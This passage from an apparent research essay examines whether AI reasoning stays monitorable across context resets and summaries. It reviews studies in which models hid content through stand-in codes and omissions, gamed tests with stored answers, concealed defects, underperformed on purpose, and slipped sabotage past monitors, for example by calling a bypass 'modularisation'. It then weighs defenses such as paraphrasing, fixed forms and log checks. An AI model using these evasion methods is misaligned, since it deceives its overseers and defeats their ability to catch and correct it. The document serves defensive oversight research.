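The tighter cap gave more monitorable reasoning, although the model with the longest cap did slightly better at the tasks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a long cap encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning. The result modestly supports tight limits, but it comes from one small model, and the hint test doesn't measure whether the wording is ordinary or whether later work depends on it.

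By contrast, Anwar and colleagues found that shorter reasoning was less monitorable. Both findings could be true if a mild length limit mostly removes padding and a harsh one removes reasoning steps. A cap of 4,096 tokens allows far more text than the 230 tokens to which GPT-OSS-120B shrank its reasoning. But the two studies also used different models and measures, which could also explain the difference. A typical summary is a few hundred tokens long, which is closer to the compressed reasoning than to the cap.

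InftyThink+ used resets but set only one maximum size for summaries. Comparing several would help show whether the trained model came to do best with its own summaries because they were better or because their style had become more private.

### Penalties for what the text says

A developer who finds a model reasoning about a shortcut may be tempted to penalise the reasoning. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what a model does when such a penalty falls on words it needs. The reward was

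*r* = *r*(task) − *p*(text)

where the first term rewards a correct answer and the second penalises forbidden words in the reasoning. A simple program found the words by matching strings.

In the clearest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was told a coin's starting side and, for each flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before. It had to give the final side, but training penalized it whenever its reasoning named a side. In one of three main training runs, it learned to avoid the penalty by using arbitrary stand-ins for the two sides, and it still answered 98% of questions correctly.

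To check that the model was using the stand-ins, the researchers filled in the first line of its reasoning with the same stand-in for every question. Accuracy fell to about 55%. A fixed stand-in should be right about half the time, so this is close to the accuracy expected if the model relies on the stand-in in its reasoning. When they filled in the start of the line without a stand-in, accuracy stayed at 98%.

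In another experiment, the model answered questions about stories and was penalized for using some of the characters' names. It learned to refer to those characters in other ways, and did the same for characters whose names had never appeared in its training. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly the same.

None of these runs used resets, but the coin experiment still applies fairly well to runs that do, because each line records the current side of the coin and the model works out the next line from it. A convention like this is in the model's weights, so it would survive a reset. It would probably be harder to find in a long reasoning run, because a dozen segments with one reward at the end would give the model much less feedback during training. Even with a reward for each short attempt, two of the three coin runs failed to find a convention in six hours of training. The model learned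 faster when Skaf and colleagues mixed ready-made successful examples into the training.

The stand-ins also only had to get past a word filter. A person reading the coin reasoning would notice that something had replaced the sides and could probably work out what.

A model penalised for writing something down may use stand-ins for it or leave it out, depending on whether the next segment needs the information. The coin model had to track the side to do its task, but the coding agent with the stored answers can write its documentation without knowing how it passed the tests. If a developer penalised summaries that mention shortcuts, the agent's easiest response would be to omit the shortcuts rather than learn a code for them.

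Companies generally try not to grade reasoning text, but they have done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents, but notes that Anthropic's case for its models' safety relied little on monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports the same mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough training pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that OpenAI shared a draft in advance and changed it in response to the most important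 criticisms.

A policy against grading the chain of thought may not cover summaries. A developer could easily treat them as ordinary outputs and grade them for style, completeness or tone. A reward computed from the final answer reinforces whatever text came before it, but only a reward computed from the text itself can directly penalise a model for an honest sentence.

Even a penalty for unreadable text has risks. Redwood Research thinks a small amount of pressure towards normal English might stop a model's language from drifting without making its reasoning less honest, if the drift is random or the pressure causing it is weak. But it leans against trying this, because the text might stay readable while no longer reflecting how the model reached its result, which would make the problem harder to notice.

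### Habits learned from graded answers

Developers grade a model's answers, and this can affect its reasoning even if no grader reads the reasoning. Drori and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Yan and Hewitt cite the paper for the point that reasoning can become harder to monitor simply because the same model produces both the reasoning and the graded output. Redwood Research calls the effect "output spillover".

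Rewarding a model for answers that sound harmless could plausibly change its reasoning too, in two ways. First, the same weights produce both texts, so a model that has learned to sound harmless in its answers may start to sound harmless in its reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, rewarding those answers will also reinforce that reasoning.

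Drori and colleagues' finding is about chains of thought, but both routes should be at least as strong for a summary, which is closer to a graded answer. The second route also operates across the boundary, because a summary that omits a shortcut may lead to a final report that omits it too, and a grader may prefer that report. The resulting text would probably be easy to read, but a monitor would lose the content that the assistant has learned to leave out.

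Anwar and colleagues report that Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment learned from graded outputs can carry over to tasks the model has not seen. A model may also learn concealment without graded examples. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that reads reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor found any sign of concealment. None of them showed a model disguising its reasoning, and no reward acted on the reasoning text. Yet the trained model denied defects in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and a monitor recognised only 39.5% of those denials as deceptive.

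### Training the text to be informative

If training can make text less informative, it might also do the reverse. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For a prompt *x*, they sample *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for pair *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) · [ln π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output and π is the model's own probability. Suppose there are two samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the bracket is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the output is equally likely after either text, the bracket is zero, because the reasoning revealed nothing about which output would follow.

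A private code could score well on this measure, since the model itself is the reader. The method therefore penalises the model for responding to a given text differently from how it did before training, which discourages it from giving sentences new, private meanings. When the researchers removed this constraint in the compression experiment, average length rose from 515 to 1,931 tokens, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and monitorability was 0.21 points lower.

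On the science questions, training with the constraint recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to compression and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. In the experiment with product defects, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining denials.

A third experiment closely resembles the coding agent case. The researchers started from a model that had learned to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. Its reasoning often described a general solution, but its program contained the expected answers.

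| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning did not cause the improvement, because a model trained only to write reasoning of the same average length still got past the monitor in 96% of the cases where it cheated. Even after the better training, the monitor missed more than half of the remaining cheating.

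Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to have models state what the reward favours. A language model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour. A second round of training then adds this description to half of the prompts and teaches the model to produce the same reasoning without it. The monitor flagged 85% of hacks after this training, up from 18%. The method made the models more open about the faulty goal but did little to stop them from pursuing it, and they still hacked in 79% of cases. On the task of scoring two responses, it also led the monitor to flag some models trained on the correct reward.

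Neither remedy used resets. The first would take a lot of computation to extend to long runs, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer would have to sample and score alternative continuations at many steps. Applied to a summary, it would also reward whatever helps to predict the next segment, which is sometimes the wrong thing to reward. The coding agent writes the same documentation in its next segment whether the program works or returns stored answers, so a sentence in the summary about the stored answers would earn nothing. To reward that sentence, a developer would have to score the summary on how well it lets a reader reconstruct what the agent has already done.

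## What an overseer can do at the boundary

Premise 5 is that the carried-over state is short enough to check well. A 500-token summary looks short enough, since a person can read it in a couple of minutes and a monitor model can go over it many times with different questions. How much this helps in practice depends on what else the overseer could read and on whether monitors judge short texts better than long ones.

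### States, segments or both

In the 96,000-token run described earlier, the 11 summaries total 5,500 tokens. An overseer who reads both the segments and the summaries reads 101,500 tokens, an increase of less than 6% over the segments alone.

The table shows what a monitor could catch in each case, if it noticed everything that the text plainly states.

| Problem | Summaries only | Segments only | Both |
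|---|---|---|---|
| A segment openly discusses a shortcut and the summary omits it | Missed | Caught | Caught, along with the omission |
| The summary drops a rule that the user set | Missed, unless the monitor has its own copy | Caught once the agent starts to break it | Caught before the next segment starts |
| The wording of the summary carries a hidden yes or no | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A fact sways the work but the model never mentions it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

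A monitor gets most of the benefit from reading the segments. The summaries also show it what the next segment will start from, which helps it predict that an agent is about to break a rule the summary left out.

A monitor can read each segment while the agent is writing it, so only the summary is left to check at the boundary. But on a long run the monitor's context will also fill up, and it will need its own carried-over state, which can lose the same things as the agent's. An overseer could instead use a fresh monitor for each segment, but that monitor couldn't connect events several segments apart.

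Reading the segments would have given earlier warning of the attack on Hugging Face. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later analysis indicated that a system monitoring the agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Missing evidence and missed evidence

A monitor can fail because the text lacks the evidence, or because the evidence is there and the monitor doesn't use it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put separate limits on these two failures. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program returns stored answers. Let δ be the accuracy that a perfect monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

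0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

where I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the amount of information, in nats, that the reasoning reveals about the property to someone who already knows the prompt. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the reasoning reveals 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2, so even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points. If it reveals nothing, no monitor gains anything.

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output without helping the monitor, because

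I(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + I(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

A reader of the coding agent's reasoning might be able to predict nearly every function name in its program, which would make the last term large, and still learn nothing about the stored answers. If a model needs its reasoning text for the task, the total on the left must be positive, but the last term may account for all of it. Bürger and colleagues likewise found that monitoring can fail even when the text is necessary.

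A real monitor's accuracy differs from a perfect one's by at most √(2ε), where

ε ≤ E[KL(π ‖ q)] + E[KL(g ‖ v)]

E is an average, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the first term, π is how likely the model is to produce each output after a given chain of thought, and q is the monitor's estimate of this. In the second, g is the correct judgment of an output and v is the monitor's judgment. Anwar and colleagues call the first term the information gap, although the text contains the information and the monitor misreads it. They call the second the elicitation error, which remains even if q is exactly right. They expect the elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to reason in hidden form.

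If the monitor is a copy of the model, the information gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain a result by Stickland and Korbak, in which the best monitor for a model trained to write obscure reasoning was the model itself. At a boundary, an overseer could give the state to a copy of the agent and ask what it means. But the copy might answer dishonestly, which would make the elicitation error large.

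The limit on δ also applies to a carried-over state, because it holds for any text used to predict any property. A perfect monitor can't do better with the summary than with the full log that contains it, but a real one might. Suppose a perfect monitor would be right 98% of the time with the log and 85% with the summary. If a real monitor falls 20 points short of that on the log and 3 points short on the summary, it is right 78% of the time with the log and 82% with the summary. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that the loss on the summary is small. In the coding agent's case, a small loss wouldn't help, because the summary reveals nothing about the shortcut.

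### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

Experiments by Anwar and colleagues suggest that missing evidence is the more common failure. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with loopholes. On coding tasks, programs had to pass two visible tests, and a hidden third test checked whether they really worked. On mathematics problems, any negative number earned full reward. On the third task, models translated theorems into Lean, a formal language, and even a trivial statement earned the reward if it compiled. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was exploiting the loophole.

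Another model then rated the coverage of the trained models' reasoning, on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier:

| Reward in training | Code | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task, plus satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility on the same scale was at least 3.94 in every case, so the reasoning was almost perfectly readable even when it left out most of what mattered. On mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply when the reward depended only on the task, with no pressure on the reasoning. When the reward also depended on satisfying the monitor, the coding model cheated less for about 400 steps, then went back to cheating once it had learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted.

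The reward for informative reasoning resembles the one described earlier, but lacks the constraint against private meanings. A further experiment showed why that constraint matters. Researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while making a monitor predict that it would get them wrong. Without the reward for informative reasoning, the model left out steps. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model still solved nearly 60% of the equations.

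With that reward added, one of the five models gave up on fooling the monitor and solved almost everything in full view. Three partly succeeded at both goals, for example by writing mistakes into their reasoning and then ignoring them. In the last run, the researchers had told the monitor to accept reasoning that seemed incomplete, which made leaving steps out less useful. The text became extremely informative to the model itself but unintelligible to the monitor, and the model did badly on the equations. Models turned to private text only when omission stopped working, and then not reliably, so an overseer at a boundary should look for omissions first.

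### Does a short text help the monitor?

OwlSight is a 4-billion-parameter monitor that answers any question the user puts in its prompt, from a specific one, such as whether the reasoning leaks a particular password, to a broad one, such as whether it leaks private information. During training, the system cuts a long chain of thought into overlapping windows, repeats the question and the task for each, and averages the two highest window scores. It scores at most four windows at a time. A text that fits in one window keeps that window's score.

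Suppose one window scores 0.95 because of a sentence about stored answers, and every other window scores 0.05. The average of the top two scores is 0.5, so the monitor's result for the long text is inconclusive. In a short summary, the same sentence would score 0.95. Splitting text into windows can also separate related evidence. An agent might find the file of expected outputs and say 30,000 tokens later that the tests pass, and no single window would contain both. A good summary could put them in the same paragraph.

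Yan and colleagues tested OwlSight on 15,971 chains of thought with 32,222 questions about 11 kinds of behaviour. The score is the share of cases caught times the share of innocent cases cleared, multiplied by 100. OwlSight averaged 69.57 on specific questions, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose model's 68.25, and 66.80 on broad ones, well ahead of 55.09. They also report that it copes with compressed and obfuscated reasoning. But it did less well on several of the behaviours that matter most here:

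| Behaviour | OwlSight, specific | Best other monitor, specific | OwlSight, broad | Best other monitor, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | 96.79 | 95.62 | 87.54 | 94.84 |
| Sabotage | 85.54 | 95.18 | 66.13 | 97.59 |
| Deception | 48.71 | 64.70 | 46.09 | 64.77 |
| Reward hacking | 18.04 | 43.93 | 40.89 | 57.60 |

The coding agent's shortcut is a case of reward hacking. A score of 18 could mean that a monitor catches a fifth of the cases with reward hacking and correctly clears nine-tenths of the cases without any. No other monitor did well on reward hacking either, so an overseer can't assume that a monitor will spot a shortcut just because the text describes it.

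In OpenAI's evaluation suite, monitors generally do better when the model has reasoned for longer, presumably because longer reasoning contains more evidence. The tests compare long reasoning with short reasoning, and a well-made summary might keep more of the evidence than short reasoning does. Still, the results suggest that the evidence lost in a shorter text usually matters more than the effort it saves.

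### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, OpenAI measured how much harder GPT-6 Astra is to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor always received the monitored model's input, along with its chain of thought, its actions and outputs, or all of these.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it had access to only the chain of thought, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. It also did worse on Astra at most lengths when it had access to everything. It did better on Astra when it had access to only the actions and outputs, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hints Astra had used.

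Length didn't explain all of the difference, because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol on some tests even when both models reasoned at length. These were tests of destructive actions and health questions that included a patient's opinion. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary modularisation of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. A summary that repeated Astra's description would read like a routine progress note.

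The differences were larger when researchers told the models how to write their reasoning or instructed them to evade monitoring:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from reasoning, when told to evade the monitor | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

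The last row comes from multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge. When told to underperform, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. Mentioning the monitor to Astra did not make it harder to catch on these questions, but telling it to evade the monitor did. On an internal set of coding tasks, the monitor that read Astra's reasoning then caught none of the deliberate failures. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which saw the full record, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

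Sabotage was easier to catch than deliberate underperformance. OpenAI asked the models to do a coding task while secretly disabling monitoring, moving protected weights or deploying an unapproved model. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning, but it almost never got past a specialised monitor with the full record. In one successful attempt, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored server and described this as a permitted test within genuine benchmark work. The evidence was in the record, but the monitor misjudged it. When a model underperforms deliberately, the record may contain nothing that distinguishes a deliberate mistake from an accidental one.

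Researchers instructed the models to misbehave in these tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. None of the three kinds of access is equivalent to seeing only the text that survives a compaction, but a monitor limited to that text would be poorly equipped to detect misbehavior by a model that can control what its text reveals.

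OpenAI has extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its safety overview. A company that already reads everything gains little from a shorter text. Outsiders have more reason to want one, since they often can't see the raw reasoning. OpenAI shows users summaries of the reasoning, but even these may be absent. In UK AISI's tests on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of them were missing.

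### Rewriting the state

An overseer can also change the state before the model starts the next segment. The model writes its state, a second model paraphrases it, and the next segment starts from the task and the paraphrase. Paraphrasing should remove anything hidden in the exact wording, and the overseer can log the original for a monitor to read.

Paraphrasing all reasoning as the model produces it is awkward because the model has already cached values for the original words. The system must recompute those values for each rewritten passage and everything after it. At a boundary, the system normally rebuilds the context anyway, so the paraphrase is the only extra computation. A system that keeps old cached values, as MEMENTO does, would have to discard them, or traces of the original wording could bypass the paraphraser.

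The idea of paraphrasing a model's reasoning goes back to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). The paper estimated that using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote would add 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time. At the same rates, paraphrasing only a 500-token summary after every 8,000 tokens of reasoning would add about 0.3% to the price and 3% to the waiting time. Delethink's usual setting would save much less, because nearly all of the reasoning is at some point part of the 4K-token tail that is carried forward.

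To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt had programs hide random bits in answers to general instructions and mathematics questions. A weaker model then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A 500-token summary is roughly 2 kilobytes, so about 6 bits might survive, compared with 50 in the earlier illustration. Six bits can still pick out one of 64 messages. The programs probably hid bits better than the models of 2023 could have, but later models may find better methods. Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it cannot remove a signal carried by the choice of content.

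The stricter of Roger and Greenblatt's two paraphrasers kept only what was relevant to the question. At a boundary, this could work against the overseer, because the paraphraser might delete an honest sentence about the stored answers if the next segment doesn't need that sentence. States are also full of code and file names, which a paraphraser has to copy exactly. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether it can safely swap two function calls.

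If the paraphraser is in place during training, the model may learn a code that survives it. Schulz cites an experiment in which two models were trained to communicate secretly past a paraphraser and succeeded. Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, that is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on hidden content.

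A fall in performance is harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in reasoning that had led to correct answers. They altered the reasoning in one of seven ways and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually recovered, even from false facts and random characters. Paraphrasing all the reasoning so far reduced accuracy most consistently, although the paraphrases were meant to be harmless and a manual check of 100 supported this.

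The paraphrases had removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary reasoning and 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Reasoning became 22% to 62% shorter in seven of the nine models and much longer in the other two. For one of those two, every alteration made the reasoning much longer.

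A model can therefore do worse after a paraphrase even if it hid nothing. von Recum and colleagues found that adding the word "Wait" after a paraphrase helped on logic problems by 3 percentage points when they intervened early and 0.2 when they intervened late. A developer looking for a private code could compare how much paraphrasing hurts the model before and after reinforcement learning. If it hurt more afterward, the model would have come to depend more on exact wording, though perhaps only because it relied more on expressions of doubt.

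Schulz also describes a proposal by Biddulph that would suit a boundary well. During training, a frozen copy of the model takes over at a random point, and only the last step before the handover updates the trained model. Because the frozen copy can't learn a new code, the trained model has to write something the copy already understands. Nobody had implemented this when Schulz wrote in 2025.

### Fixed formats

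A developer can also require the state to follow a form. For the coding agent, the form might have fields for the files the agent changed, the tests it ran, how the program produces the tested outputs, the claims nobody has checked, and the user's rules that still apply.

Such a form gives the model less freedom to hide content. A model can list eight next steps in 40,320 orders, enough to hide about 15 bits of information, and a program that sorts the list removes those bits. Software can also fill in some fields without using the model, including the list of changed files, the test results and, as in Constraint Pinning, the exact wording of the rules.

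More importantly, a form makes omissions harder. If the form has a field for how the program produces the tested outputs, the agent has to disclose the stored answers, leave the field blank or write something false. A monitor can notice a blank field and check a false statement against the log. But the form only covers problems that its designer thought of, and an agent may describe the stored answers with a euphemism like Astra's "modularisation".

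Schulz warns that imposing structure on reasoning could substantially reduce performance and may not work for general problems. Requiring a form only for the state should reduce performance less than requiring one for all the reasoning, since the model can still reason freely within each segment. But the form takes up space in the state. If the oversight fields need 150 tokens, they use 30% of a 500-token summary but about 59% of a 256-token state.

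### Checking the state against the log

A monitor can check whether each claim in the state is true with relatively little work. A 500-token summary contains perhaps twenty claims, and the monitor can search the log for evidence of each. It is harder to check whether the state leaves out something important, because the monitor has to look through the whole log without knowing where the omitted information is.

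A monitor like OwlSight suggests a way to organise the second check. The overseer puts the same question to the segment and to the state, for example whether the agent got its result by a method that wouldn't work on real data:

| Segment | State | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The state discloses the problem |
| Yes | No | The state omits it |
| No | Yes | The state invents it, or the monitor missed it in the segment |
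| No | No | There was no problem, or both texts conceal it |

The most useful result is "yes" for the segment and "no" for the state. The overseer can then add the missing fact to the state, or stop the run and ask a person to look. This comparison would have caught the coding agent if the monitor had flagged the stored answers as a problem, which it might not have done, given OwlSight's scores on reward hacking. The comparison also requires a readable log, which customers don't have when a provider encrypts the reasoning.

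### Slow drift

A monitor that compares each state only with the one before it can miss a change that builds up over many boundaries. Suppose the coding agent had been honest in its first summary after taking the shortcut, and its later summaries had described the program as follows:

1. The tests pass, but only because the program returns stored answers. It still needs a real converter.
2. The tests pass. The converter still needs to handle inputs outside the tests.
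3. The tests pass. Handling of other inputs could be improved.
4. The tests pass. Further improvements to the converter are optional.
5. The converter is finished and tested.

Each version is a plausible summary of the one before it, but the fifth contradicts the first. The agent may not have intended this, because in each segment it works from the summary it received and has no reason to doubt it.

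The total change depends on whether the small changes point the same way. Suppose a monitor flags any change larger than 10 units on some scale, and each of 11 boundaries changes the state by 4 units, so the monitor flags none of them. If the directions are random, the state typically ends up about 4 × √11, or 13 units, from where it started. If they all agree, it ends up 44 units away.

There is reason to expect them to agree, because Salle and colleagues found that losses of rules added up from one summary to the next. Paraphrasing at every boundary could add to the problem by removing expressions of doubt.

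A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If it flags 1% of honest changes, it will flag about 10% of honest runs with 11 boundaries. A state should change a great deal as the work progresses, so comparing each state with the first one isn't enough either. The overseer needs to track particular items, such as the user's rules, the agent's permissions and whether anyone has checked a result, and require a log entry for every change to them. In the example, nothing in the log would support the change from "could be improved" to "optional".

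An overseer could also have a fresh model rebuild the state from the full log every few boundaries. Errors could then accumulate only until the next rebuild, though each rebuild would require reading the whole log.

The overseer's checks can also cause drift. Schulz notes that fixing the problems a monitor finds tends to select for problems it can't find, even if nobody trains the model against the monitor. Something similar could happen within a single run if the agent has to rewrite every state that the monitor rejects. If the monitor misses 20% of misleading states and the agent gets five independent attempts, the chance that at least one misleading state gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. When the monitor rejects a state, someone should therefore examine the log before the agent tries again.
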